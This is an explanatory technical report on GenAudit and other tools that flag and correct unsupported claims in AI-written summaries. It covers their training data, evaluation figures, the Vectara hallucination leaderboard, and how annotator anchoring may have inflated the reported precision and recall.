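# GenAudit and other tools that correct unsupported claims in AI-written summaries

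## Unsupported claims in summaries, and the tools that correct them

Language models sometimes write summaries containing claims that the source document does not support. Correction tools try to repair these by comparing the finished summary with the document, marking the unsupported claims and proposing a fix for each. One such tool is GenAudit, which Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Northeastern universities presented in *GENAUDIT* (2024). GenAudit is free for anyone to use, and companies sell other correction tools.

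*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from an older dataset, in which a language model summarised a short passage about the Booker Prize for fiction. The passage puts three British writers, two Americans and an Australian on "this year's shortlist" and mentions that the prize is in its 46th year. The model summarised it as a discussion of the 2014 Man Booker Prize shortlist and its contenders. The number 2014 appears nowhere in the passage as quoted, but every human annotator for the older dataset had judged the summary sentence consistent with the passage.

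The passage here is the source document, the text the summary should be based on. A claim is a statement in the summary that can be checked against the source, either a whole sentence or a single fact within it (an atomic claim), such as the year. The evidence is anything in the source that bears on the claim, in this case the phrase "this year's" and the remark about the 46th year. A summary is faithful if it has no unsupported claims. A checker is a model or program that determines whether the source supports a claim. If the checker flags the claim, an editor, which is also a model or program and sometimes the same one, proposes an edit that deletes, replaces or rewrites it. Here the edit might delete "2014" or replace it with "46th".

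### Unsupported is not the same as false

The added year is correct, since the 46th Booker Prize was the 2014 prize. It is still unsupported, because a claim is unsupported if the source contradicts it or does not contain it, whether or not it is true.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses the word hallucination, the usual name for made-up content, only for claims that no credible source can verify. It found that human-written summaries in a dataset of science news scored below the average of five models when the checker used only the source, but their scores recovered once it could also use outside knowledge. Presumably the human writers had added background they knew to be right, some of which a tool that checks only against the source would have flagged.

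Unsupported claims also differ in how they part from the source. Ding and colleagues give exact definitions, with $D$ for the source document, $E$ for outside knowledge and $s$ for a sentence of the summary:

- A contradiction is a sentence whose opposite follows from the source ($D \vDash \neg s$). One article had José Aldo defending his belt for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. The summary made it McGregor's eighth defence.
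- A fabrication neither follows from the source nor conflicts with it, and outside knowledge does not rescue it ($D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$, $E \cup D \nvDash s$). A golf report described a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record. The summary credited the record to one player's two.
- A sentence is "out-dependent" if it follows from the source only with the help of outside knowledge ($D \nvDash s$ but $E \cup D \vDash s$). The Booker year belongs here.

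An editor can usually correct a claim that contradicts the source by replacing the wrong value with the right one from the source. If the summary adds a claim that isn't in the source, there is often nothing to replace it with, so the editor can only delete or soften it.

### Counting the errors, and the checker's errors

Suppose a batch of summaries contains 100 claims, 5 of them unsupported. A checker flags 6 claims, 4 of which are unsupported.

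- The base rate, the share of claims that are unsupported before any checking, is 5 in 100, or 5%.
- Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, is 4 in 6, or 67%.
- Recall, the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, is 4 in 5, or 80%.
- The other 2 flags are false alarms: supported claims that the checker flagged anyway.

One unsupported claim has slipped through, and if somebody accepts every edit, two good claims get changed for no reason.

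Precision depends on the base rate of unsupported claims. If the same checker is used on a better summariser, with only 1 unsupported claim in 100, then 1,000 claims will include 10 unsupported ones, and the checker will catch 8 of them. But it will still flag 2 in every 95 supported claims, or about 21 of the other 990. Its precision drops to 8 in 29, or about 28%. So a precision figure from a test on weak, error-prone models will overstate how precise a tool is on strong ones.

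### How often models add unsupported claims

The answer depends a good deal on whether one counts words, sentences or whole summaries.

Krishna and colleagues had eight models summarise news articles, Reddit posts and transcripts of doctor's visits, and human annotators marked the errors. Overall, 3.97% of words were wrong, ranging from 1.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo to almost 22% for Falcon-7B, a small open model. All eight models are from the GPT-4 generation or earlier and are now outdated.

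Ding and colleagues counted sentences and included newer models. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 summary sentences and found a contradiction or fabrication in about 6% of GPT-5's sentences, 32% of those by the small open model Qwen3-8B, and only 3% of those by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those percentages exclude cases like the Booker year. Out-dependent sentences made up another 9% across all models. For GPT-5, out-dependent and ambiguous sentences together made up 16%, so a strict reader could object to as many as 22% of its sentences.

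The documents were harder than usual, though. They came from an earlier dataset, FaithBench. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the dataset's makers picked the articles on which automatic checkers disagreed most often. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means a model answers from documents that a search has fetched.) Ordinary articles should give lower rates.

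Unsupported claims probably remain a problem in summaries of specialist material. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports one annotator's scores for 51 cases in which three models summarised clinical trial records, on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Of the six dimensions scored, unsupported claims had the worst mean, at 1.55. Statistical accuracy averaged 2.73, so the models mostly reproduced the numbers correctly but still added material that could not be traced to the records. Because the scores come from a single annotator, they cannot be converted into a rate of unsupported claims.

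### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* covers far more models than any of these, with more than 130 by the spring of 2025. Vectara, which sells tools for building AI systems on a customer's own documents, has run this public ranking since 2023.

Vectara gives each model a set of articles and a prompt that tells it to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. It excludes articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara separately reports the share of articles each model summarised, so that skipped articles are still visible.

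The original test used about 1,000 short articles, with a median length of roughly 217 words according to Tamber and colleagues. By August 2025 the leading models had rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, too close together for the ranking to mean much. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The subjects include law, medicine and finance, and Vectara classes about half of the articles as high-complexity text, such as the reference manual for a computer chip.

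Rates rose sharply. The best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much stronger at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Vectara had expected the rise, and its breakdown fits its explanation, since longer and more complex articles produced higher rates. The prompt and apparently the HHEM version changed at the same time, so the jump doesn't show that models got worse. The launch figures are also a year old, and newer models are now available.

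These rates are counted per summary, so one unfaithful claim makes the whole summary count as unfaithful. This makes them look high beside rates counted per sentence. If each sentence independently has a probability $p$ of being unfaithful, a summary of $n$ sentences has a probability $1-(1-p)^n$ of containing at least one unfaithful sentence. The summaries that Ding and colleagues labelled averaged about five sentences, so GPT-5's rate of 6% per sentence would mean that 27% of summaries contain an unfaithful sentence. Vectara's figure for GPT-5 appears lower, though the announcement lists it only as "above 10%". Such a gap could arise because documents were chosen for their difficulty or because unfaithful sentences cluster in a few summaries.

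Errors by Vectara's checker, HHEM, could also distort the published rates, because no human reads the summaries that Vectara ranks. If HHEM catches a share $r$ of bad summaries and wrongly fails a share $f$ of good ones, then a model whose true rate of bad summaries is $b$ gets a published rate of $rb + f(1-b)$. With invented but plausible values of $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, a model with a true rate of 2% would get a published rate of 6.5%, most of it from false alarms. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested the open version of HHEM against human labels on four datasets. Its average balanced accuracy on whole summaries was 66%. (Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed, so a coin toss gets 50%.) HHEM was at a disadvantage on one of the four datasets, FaithBench, because it had helped to pick the hard articles.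 The commercial version used for the new leaderboard may well do better.

Vectara also has a commercial interest here, since its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering readers HHEM and a product named Vectara Hallucination Corrector. The ranking is still useful for comparing models on the same documents, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often a summary contains an unsupported claim. For a strong model of late 2025 and a long or technical source, about one summary in ten seems a fair working guess, and anyone interested in a particular kind of document would need to measure the rate for it.

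### Correcting text after a model has written it

*Evidence-based factual error correction* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2021), published before ChatGPT, set out the task of editing a claim so that the evidence supports it better. Fact-checking datasets contained plenty of claims with evidence and a verdict, but no corrected versions to use as training data. Thorne and Vlachos therefore masked parts of claims and had a language model, T5, fill the gaps using the evidence. In a human evaluation, their system produced accurate corrections for five times as many claims as an earlier system, even though the earlier system was given the correct evidence and theirs had to retrieve its own.

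Gao, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *RARR*, extended correction from single claims to the output of any text-generating model. Their system searches the web for evidence, then edits the unsupported parts of the text and tries to change the rest as little as possible. Preserving the original matters because an editor can make any text faithful by deleting nearly all of it. RARR preserved far more than earlier editing models had. A year later, GenAudit used a single source document instead of the web and suggested edits for a person to accept or reject.

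Tools of this kind differ a lot on the inside, and some do several jobs in one pass of a single model. The work still breaks down into five steps, which would go like this for the Booker sentence:

1. Split the summary into claims. The sentence makes at least two: that the passage is about the Man Booker shortlist, and that the shortlist is the one for 2014.
2. Find the evidence for each claim. For the year, that means the phrase "this year's shortlist" and the remark about the prize's 46th year.
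3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The shortlist passes. The year does not, unless the checker draws on knowledge from outside the passage.
4. Edit what failed. Deleting "2014" is the smallest change that makes the sentence faithful.
5. Review the edit. A person looks at the struck-out year next to the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. Someone who knows the prize might reasonably keep the year and note where it came from. A fully automatic system makes the change without asking, which leaves the review to whoever reads the summary next.

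## How GenAudit turns a sentence and its source into a suggested edit

GenAudit checks a summary one sentence at a time. For each sentence, a language model reads the source document, lists the numbers of the source sentences that serve as evidence, and then writes a corrected version of the summary sentence. A simple text comparison turns the corrected version into the deletions and replacements that the user sees. The model finds the evidence, judges the claims and edits them in one pass. It gives no separate verdict, so a sentence counts as supported if the model copies it out unchanged.

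### The training data

The model learned to do this from USB (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Wikipedia articles in which the overview at the top of each article serves as the summary and the rest serves as the source document. An overview mostly summarises what follows, but it often includes facts that appear nowhere else in the article. For every overview sentence in 1,988 articles, paid annotators marked a minimal set of sentences from the rest of the article that supported it, and they deleted any part of the overview that had no support. If the overview and the article disagreed, they made the smallest change that removed the conflict. On average they deleted about 22% of the overview's words and added about 2%.

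Each training example includes a sentence before and after editing, along with its evidence. These examples differ from the text GenAudit has to check because people wrote the sentences, not language models, and much of what the annotators removed was probably true but missing from the body of the article.

The annotation was careful for the roughly $6,000 it cost. Of 174 crowd workers who tried a qualifying task, 28 passed, and after the first 300 articles the researchers kept only the three best workers. Each article had a single annotator. The researchers then trained a model to predict unsupported words and had workers recheck the sentences the model flagged as most suspicious, about 20% of the total.

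Human edits were much better training data than automatically generated errors. Earlier researchers had generated errors by swapping names and numbers in good summaries, or by masking words and having a language model fill the gaps. In the USB experiments, Krishna and colleagues trained the same small model on each kind of data and counted how often its correction exactly matched the annotator's. It matched about 1% of the time after training on automatic errors and 33% of the time after training on the human edits. With only a twentieth of the human edits, it still matched 11% of the time.

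USB was originally a benchmark, so its makers used only 40% of the articles for training and kept 40% for testing and 20% for choosing between versions of a model. They also excluded two of its six subject areas, landmarks and newspapers, from training. For GenAudit, Krishna and colleagues shuffled the articles and used 94% for training, 3% for choosing between versions and 3% for testing, with all six subjects in the training set. They wanted as much training data as possible, and as varied as possible, so that the tool would work on documents quite unlike Wikipedia articles.

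The earlier USB results support that choice. They are reported as F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is low if either is low. With 40 training articles about companies, disasters or schools, a small model scored between 3 and 7 out of 100 at marking unsupported words in other articles on the same subject. With 607 biographies to train on, it scored between 41 and 54 on those three subjects. So for this task, more data helped far more than data on the right subject. However, the new split leaves only about 60 articles for testing (3% of 1,988), and about three-quarters of the dataset is biographies.

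### What goes into the model and what comes out

The input begins with an instruction to find the evidence and revise the claim. The source document follows, with a number before each sentence (SENT0, SENT1 and so on), and then the summary sentences that precede the one being checked. The sentence being checked comes last, under the label "claim", so a claim in GenAudit is a whole sentence. GenAudit includes the earlier summary sentences so that the model can resolve references such as "he" or "the company".

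The paper's sample comes from the article on the actor Micheal Ward. The claim is: His films include "Blue Story" (2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020). Sentence 17 of the source describes 2019 as Ward's breakout year, and sentence 18 puts his leading role in *Blue Story* "in the same year". The output that the model should learn to produce is:

- EVIDENCE: SENT18
- REVISION: His films include "Blue Story".

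The revision removes two details. The first is the year 2018, which contradicts the source. The source dates the film to 2019, and the film did come out in November 2019. The annotator could have changed the year to 2019 but deleted it instead. The second is Ward's part in *The Old Guard*, which is real but missing from the source text, possibly because USB's makers dropped tables and lists from the articles and Wikipedia often lists an actor's films in a table. The output doesn't show which deletion removed an error and which removed a correct fact.

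The evidence line lists only sentence 18, although a reader also needs sentence 17 to see that 2018 is wrong. USB's annotators marked evidence for the edited sentence, which no longer contains a year, so GenAudit shows evidence for the text that remains. A user who wants to know why the tool deleted something may have to search the source.

### From a revised sentence to a marked edit

To show the change, a program splits the old and new sentences into words, lines up the words they share, and marks the rest. In the Ward example, the sentences share five words, *His films include "Blue Story"*, so the program marks the other six, *(2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020)*, as deleted. If the new sentence has different words in the same place, the program shows a replacement instead of a deletion.

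Krishna and colleagues used the same comparison to score models automatically. They counted words that the annotator removed or replaced as unsupported and words that the model removed or replaced as flagged, then calculated precision and recall from the overlap.

The method takes little work, but it has some odd effects. In the Ward sentence, the harmless word "and" counts as an error because it had to be deleted along with the second film. Suppose a model deletes *The Old Guard* and its date but leaves 2018 unchanged. It has caught five of the six words counted as errors, so its recall is 83% and its precision is 100%, even though it missed the only false statement in the sentence. A model that makes the right deletions but changes 2018 to 1918 gets full marks, because the score depends on which words a model changes, not on what it replaces them with. Krishna and colleagues therefore had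 human raters judge the quality of replacements.

### Training a large model on two graphics cards

GenAudit's main model is a fine-tuned version of Flan-UL2, an open model from Google with about 20 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store several working numbers for each weight as well as the weight itself. Krishna and colleagues had two graphics cards with about 49 GB of memory each, so they combined two standard ways of saving memory.

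The first, 4-bit quantisation, rounds the weights so that each takes half a byte instead of the usual two. Flan-UL2 then needs about 10 GB instead of 40 GB. The rounding loses some detail, but usually not enough to matter much.

The second, low-rank adapters, leaves the rounded weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. If $W$ is such a matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

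$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. GenAudit uses $r = 8$ and $\alpha = 32$. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, that means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

The GenAudit adapter for the smaller model Flan-T5-XL, *genaudit-usb-flant5xl*, is 19 MB. A full copy of the same model trained earlier on one of the USB tasks, *usb-fixing_factuality-flant5xl*, is 11.4 GB, or 600 times as large. Kundan Krishna, first author of both papers, trained the earlier model and posted both sets of files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the username kundank. Anyone using the adapter still has to download the original model. Training each GenAudit model took ten passes through the data and between 30 and 70 hours.

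### The limit on length

Memory also limited how much text the model could read at once. During training, the input could be at most 3,050 tokens and the output at most 150. The input also includes the instruction, the sentence numbers and the summary so far, which leaves room for a source document of perhaps 2,000 words. About 32% of USB's source documents are longer.

Krishna and colleagues shortened long articles by dropping sections that held no evidence for any summary sentence, one at a time, until the rest fit. They could do this because annotators had already marked the evidence. A new document has no such marks, and users want the tool partly to find that evidence.

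None of the ways around this problem is good. Cutting the document short makes the model flag claims whose evidence was in the missing part. Another option is to split the document into pieces, check the summary against each one, and accept a claim if any piece supports it. That would fail for claims that combine facts from different pieces, and 27% of USB's summary sentences rest on four or more source sentences. Flan models can in principle take longer inputs than they saw in training, using more memory as the input grows, but GenAudit's reported accuracy doesn't measure how well that works. Trimming the training inputs also gave the model less practice at ignoring irrelevant material than it needs for long documents.

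A news story or a short transcript should fit within the limit, but a contract or a full patient record won't. The longest articles in Vectara's current leaderboard test, at 32,000 tokens, are ten times the limit.

### Eight models on the Wikipedia test

Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on USB and compared them with two OpenAI models that they only prompted. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo eight worked examples and GPT-4 four. The test used the 3% of USB held back from training. The figures are percentages; the first three columns are for finding unsupported words and the last is for finding the evidence sentences.

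| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 84.5 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| Flan-UL2, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 87.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 73.0 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 80.5 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Falcon-7B, fine-tuned | 69.0 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 74.9 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 38.0 | 63.9 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
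| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 38.8 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 48.2 |

The three Flan models did best. They are encoder-decoder models, in which one part reads the whole input, interpreting each word using the words before and after it, and a second part writes the output. The other fine-tuned models are decoder-only and process text from left to right, as most chatbots do. The test set had about 60 articles, so the 0.8-point gap between the top two models is probably due to chance. Krishna and colleagues then used Flan-UL2, which had the highest precision.

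The gap between the fine-tuned models and GPT-4 is far too big to be chance, but the test favoured the fine-tuned models. Whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of convention. In the USB paper's example, an American annotator would probably accept that someone born in Los Angeles is from California, but might not make the same inference about a city in an unfamiliar country. Three people did most of the annotation, and the fine-tuned models could learn their habits from more than 1,800 articles, while GPT-4 had only four examples. The annotators also marked only a minimal set of evidence sentences, so a model that listed other relevant sentences lost precision. This may partly explain why GPT-4 found 74% of the evidence sentences but had a precision of only 39%.

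The errors were also of a familiar kind. A model fine-tuned on USB learns from Wikipedia overviews that contain many dates and titles the rest of the article doesn't support, and about a fifth of the words in these overviews usually have to be deleted. In the model-written summaries that Krishna and colleagues later had people annotate, only about 4% of the words were wrong.

Still, prompted models of that time were poor at making small corrections. When human raters in the USB study compared fixes by GPT-3.5-turbo with those by a fine-tuned Flan-T5, they judged that GPT-3.5-turbo had removed more unsupported material in 38% of cases, against 18% for Flan-T5. But it had also removed more correct material in 24% of cases (against 3%) and added more new facts in 67% (against 2%). It tended to write a new summary instead of repairing the old one. In the GenAudit test, GPT-4 was instructed to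 change the text only when necessary, but its edits to model-written summaries still added almost 9% more words.

Fine-tuning seems to have made modest open models much better at this task, though by less than the Wikipedia test suggests. On summaries written by language models, Flan-UL2's recall dropped to about 40%, level with GPT-4's, though GPT-4 raised many more false alarms. Both tests used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so neither shows how a current model would perform.

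Newer models also do worse on real errors than on constructed ones. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) covers a related task, finding wrong words in human-written text without a source document to compare it with. GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on 147 real errors, taken from published corrections, than on errors the researchers had made by replacing words. The real errors often required background knowledge or involved more than a simple word swap.

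### The interface and the package

GenAudit shows the source document on the left and the summary on the right. Suggested deletions appear in red, with any replacements in green. When the user moves to a line of the summary, blue highlighting marks the evidence for it in the source. The user can accept or reject each edit or type a different one, and the model then checks the new text. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow because the models are large.

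Users can also edit the source document, so they can test the checker by deleting the sentence that supports a claim. A good checker should then flag that claim.

The tool also comes as a Python package that other programs can call. In the package's own example, Krishna and colleagues check three sentences about Carnegie Mellon University against a short passage. The last sentence says a magazine ranked the university's business school 15th, whereas the passage says 12th. The package returns these fields for it:

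| Field | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `txt` | the sentence as it was | ranked 15th |
| `evidence_labels` | numbers of the evidence sentences, counting from 0 | 3 |
| `todelete_spans` | where the text to remove starts and ends, in characters | 30 to 35 |
| `replacement_strings` | what to put there, or nothing for a plain deletion | 12th |
| `edited_txt` | the sentence with every edit made | ranked 12th |
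| `success` | apparently, whether the check ran properly | True |

Another sentence in the example says that three institutions merged to form the university, but one of them, the "Cranberry Lemon Institute", is invented. GenAudit deletes the invented name and replaces the comma between the two real ones with "and" to keep the sentence grammatical. The output lists these as two separate edits, although only the deletion corrects a factual error, and a user who accepts only one gets a garbled list.

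The fields do not include a confidence score, so a program cannot use them to show a reviewer the most doubtful edits first.

The package runs on the user's own computer, so confidential documents can stay there. Flan-UL2 needs a powerful graphics card, but smaller checkers are available. When starting the program, the user can also add a second model that answers questions about the document, and can choose to save the document and the edited answers to a folder. If the second model is one of OpenAI's, which the package allows, the text is sent to OpenAI.

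### Is GenAudit still maintained?

The GenAudit models seem to have changed little, if at all, since their release. In 2024, Krishna's Hugging Face page listed four models, built on Flan-UL2, Flan-T5-XXL, Flan-T5-XL and Mistral-7B, all dated 29 February of that year. At that time, the history of the main model, *genaudit-usb-flanul2*, contained only the original upload. The smaller *genaudit-usb-flant5xl* still had only its original files eleven months after Krishna posted them.

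Version 0.1.1 of the package replaced version 0.1 in January 2025 or later, since the software used to upload it came out that month. The documentation for 0.1.1 has a few more launch commands than the old one, but its worked example gives the same output. Version 0.1.1 was still current in November 2026. It requires Python 3.9, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025.

Anyone who adopts GenAudit today should therefore expect to maintain it themselves and run it in an isolated environment with the old version of Python. The published training data and method may now be more useful than the models, since a team could use them to fine-tune a newer model that can process longer documents.

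## How often GenAudit is right, and how to make it flag more

In a human evaluation by Krishna and colleagues, GenAudit flagged about 40% of the wrong words in summaries written by language models, and about 95% of the words it flagged were wrong. The models date from 2023 or earlier, but these figures are still the main evidence on how the tool performs on text outside Wikipedia.

### The human evaluation

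Krishna and colleagues randomly picked 30 BBC news articles, 30 transcripts of doctor's visits and 30 Reddit posts about personal experiences. Each of the eight models summarised them, and the fine-tuned Flan-UL2 checked all 720 summaries.

Two freelance fact-checkers who had passed a qualifying test then went through the results in a modified version of GenAudit's interface. They accepted or rejected each edit and each evidence sentence, fixed any errors the tool had missed, and added any evidence it had left out. The interface hid the names of the summarising models and shuffled their order. The annotators set aside sentences that broke off or made no sense. (Falcon-7B sometimes wrote more instructions instead of a summary.)

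Counted in words, as on the Wikipedia test, the base rate was 3.97%, GenAudit's recall was 40.4% and its precision was 95.0%. In 10,000 words of summary, that works out as follows:

- About 397 words are wrong.
- GenAudit catches 160 of them and raises 8 false alarms.
- It misses the other 237.

If someone accepts every edit GenAudit suggests, about 2.4% of the words are still wrong. A red mark is strong evidence of an error, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the text is correct, because unmarked text still has more than half the error rate of the original summary.

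GenAudit caught some errors that a hurried reader could easily miss. In one news summary, GPT-4 attributed a statement by the president of the European Union to the UK. In another, it dated a football association's statement to 10 November 2016, although the article gave no date. The real date was 17 November, so GPT-4 was probably reproducing it inaccurately from its training data. In a summary of a doctor's visit, it wrote that the patient had recently been eating less healthily, when the doctor had only mentioned that chocolate might be causing the blood sugar problem.

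When GenAudit suggested new wording instead of a deletion, the annotators accepted 78% of the replacements. The published percentages are consistent with 43 acceptances out of 55, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 87%. The results for finding evidence are more certain. GenAudit found 91% of the evidence sentences, and 95% of the sentences it highlighted were relevant. For 86% of summary sentences, the highlighted evidence was enough to judge the sentence.

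### Results by source and by summariser

Results vary widely around the averages. All figures below are percentages, and the last column gives the calculated share of words that would still be wrong if somebody accepted every edit.

| | Wrong before checking | Recall | Precision | Still wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source document** | | | | |
| BBC news | 4.5 | 55.0 | 98.7 | 2.0 |
| Doctor's visits | 2.7 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 1.5 |
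| Reddit posts | 4.9 | 22.5 | 92.4 | 3.8 |
| **Summarising model** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.1 | 29.1 | 89.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-pro | 1.8 | 27.8 | 78.7 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 23.8 | 92.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.3 | 43.4 | 95.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama2-7B | 4.3 | 30.2 | 89.3 | 3.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 9.7 | 34.0 | 96.0 | 6.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 21.8 | 48.0 | 97.5 | 11.4 |

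Recall was more than twice as high on news as on Reddit posts. One likely reason is that GenAudit was trained mostly on Wikipedia biographies, which resemble news more than they resemble rambling personal stories. Errors in news summaries often involve names and dates, which are also common in Wikipedia overviews. Errors in summaries of personal stories may have more to do with what happened and why. In one Reddit post, burnt toast set off a fire alarm at work, and Gemini-pro's summary implied that there had been a fire. GenAudit caught that error, but its training may lead it to miss similar ones.

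The choice of summariser affected the error rate more than the checking did. In GPT-3.5-turbo's unchecked summaries, 1.1% of the words were wrong. After GenAudit's corrections, GPT-4's summaries reached that level, but the other six models' summaries stayed above it. Someone using Llama2-7B with GenAudit in 2023 would have had fewer errors by switching to GPT-3.5-turbo without a checker.

Precision stayed high on the models with the fewest errors, where a checker has the most chances to raise a false alarm, because GenAudit rarely flags a supported word (fewer than one in a thousand overall). But the counts for single models are small. The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo are consistent with 34 correct flags out of 38, and those for Gemini-pro with 48 out of 61. One wrongly deleted phrase could change either model's precision by ten points, and GPT-4's perfect score is uncertain for the same reason.

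### GPT-4, FAVA and the other checkers

Krishna and colleagues then ran four other checkers on the same summaries and scored them against the same annotations. Here are the results for 10,000 words, of which 397 are wrong:

| Checker | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Wrong words caught | False alarms | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2, fine-tuned | 40.4 | 95.0 | 160 | 8 | 18 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 40.7 | 28.5 | 161 | 405 | 880 |
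| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 35.1 | 45.2 | 139 | 169 | 16 |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 25.8 | 74.2 | 102 | 35 | 12 |
| FAVA | 14.2 | 31.3 | 56 | 123 | 43 |

GPT-4 caught as many errors as Flan-UL2, but with about 50 times as many false alarms. Many of these must come from rewording, since GPT-4 added 880 words to the text. A reviewer would have had to read 566 flagged words to find the 161 that were actual errors.

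FAVA, an open model that Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) presented in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, caught the fewest errors, but this test was very different from the task it was built for. FAVA corrects answers to open questions, such as a request for a biography, by fetching five Wikipedia documents and comparing the answer with them. It also treats opinions as errors. Mishra and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted errors, typically about three each, so it learned from text with far more errors than most summaries have.

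FAVA did well for its time on chatbot answers, the kind of text it was built to check. It had an F1 of about 80 at detecting which sentences contained an error, compared with 61 to 74 for prompted GPT-4, which had no retrieved documents to work from. Newer models have since scored higher. In *FRED* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 89.7 at the same yes-or-no task on the FAVA dataset, and a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a much smaller open model, did better overall. FAVA's poor result on the GenAudit summaries is mostly evidence that a checker built for one kind of text can fail on another.

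### Did the annotators lean towards the tool?

All of these scores depend on the judgments of two annotators who saw Flan-UL2's edits before forming their own view. Their instructions were to accept the tool's valid suggestions first, then look for errors it had missed. People tend to favor the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring, and this could have inflated GenAudit's scores in two ways. If an annotator accepts a doubtful flag that should have been rejected, a false alarm is counted as a caught error, which raises both precision and recall. Annotators who trust the tool may also read the unmarked text less closely, and any errors they overlook are not counted as misses, which raises recall.

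The agreement between the two annotators gives a hint. Both of them reviewed the same 232 summaries, about a third of the total, and their Cohen's kappa on which words were wrong was 62.7 on a scale to 100. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each marked words at random. With only 4% of words wrong, $p_e$ is already about 92%, because most of the time neither person marks anything. A kappa of 0.627 then means that they agreed on about 97% of words. That sounds almost perfect, but if each of them marked about 4% of the words, only around 64% of one annotator's marks matched the other's.

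The annotators agreed with GenAudit's flags 95% of the time and with each other's marks about 64% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, since GenAudit presumably flags the clearest errors and people have to find the rest. But if both annotators accepted the same 160 words from the tool, they agreed on only about 40% of the errors they had to find themselves. If some of those disagreements were oversights, the summaries contained more than 397 errors per 10,000 words and GenAudit's real recall was below 40%.

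Studies of other annotation tasks have measured anchoring directly. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) is the closest parallel. Trained students labelled the grammar of 360 sentences, some from scratch and others by correcting the output of one of two grammar programs. The two programs did equally well against the labels made from scratch. But each program beat the other when measured against corrected versions of its own output, and between 31% and 49% of its measured errors disappeared. If anchoring hid half of GenAudit's false alarms in the same way, the tool's real precision would be about 90%.

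The effect can be much larger when the task is a matter of opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotes from community discussions. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.47 when compared with labels from people who worked unaided, and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Checking a date against a source leaves less room for opinion, though GenAudit's annotators evidently disagreed a good deal.

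By contrast, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, found little sign that suggestions make professionals careless. They planted errors in translations and made sure the AI left them unmarked. Translators who could see the AI's other marks caught 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for those working without help. However, the planted errors were glaring (one sentence ended in "squirrels are never"). The translators with AI marks also recorded 1.63 errors per passage, close to the AI's own 1.51, while those without recorded 0.45, which suggests that the first group kept many marks they would probably never have made themselves.

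That pattern would mainly inflate GenAudit's precision. If an annotator working alone would have rejected a quarter of the flags that these annotators accepted, which is a harsh assumption, precision would fall from 95% to about 71%, and recall would fall to about 34%. The 95% is therefore best treated as the top of a plausible range. Krishna and colleagues could have avoided the problem by having people judge each summary before seeing any edits, as the annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how to label what a text reveals about its speaker.

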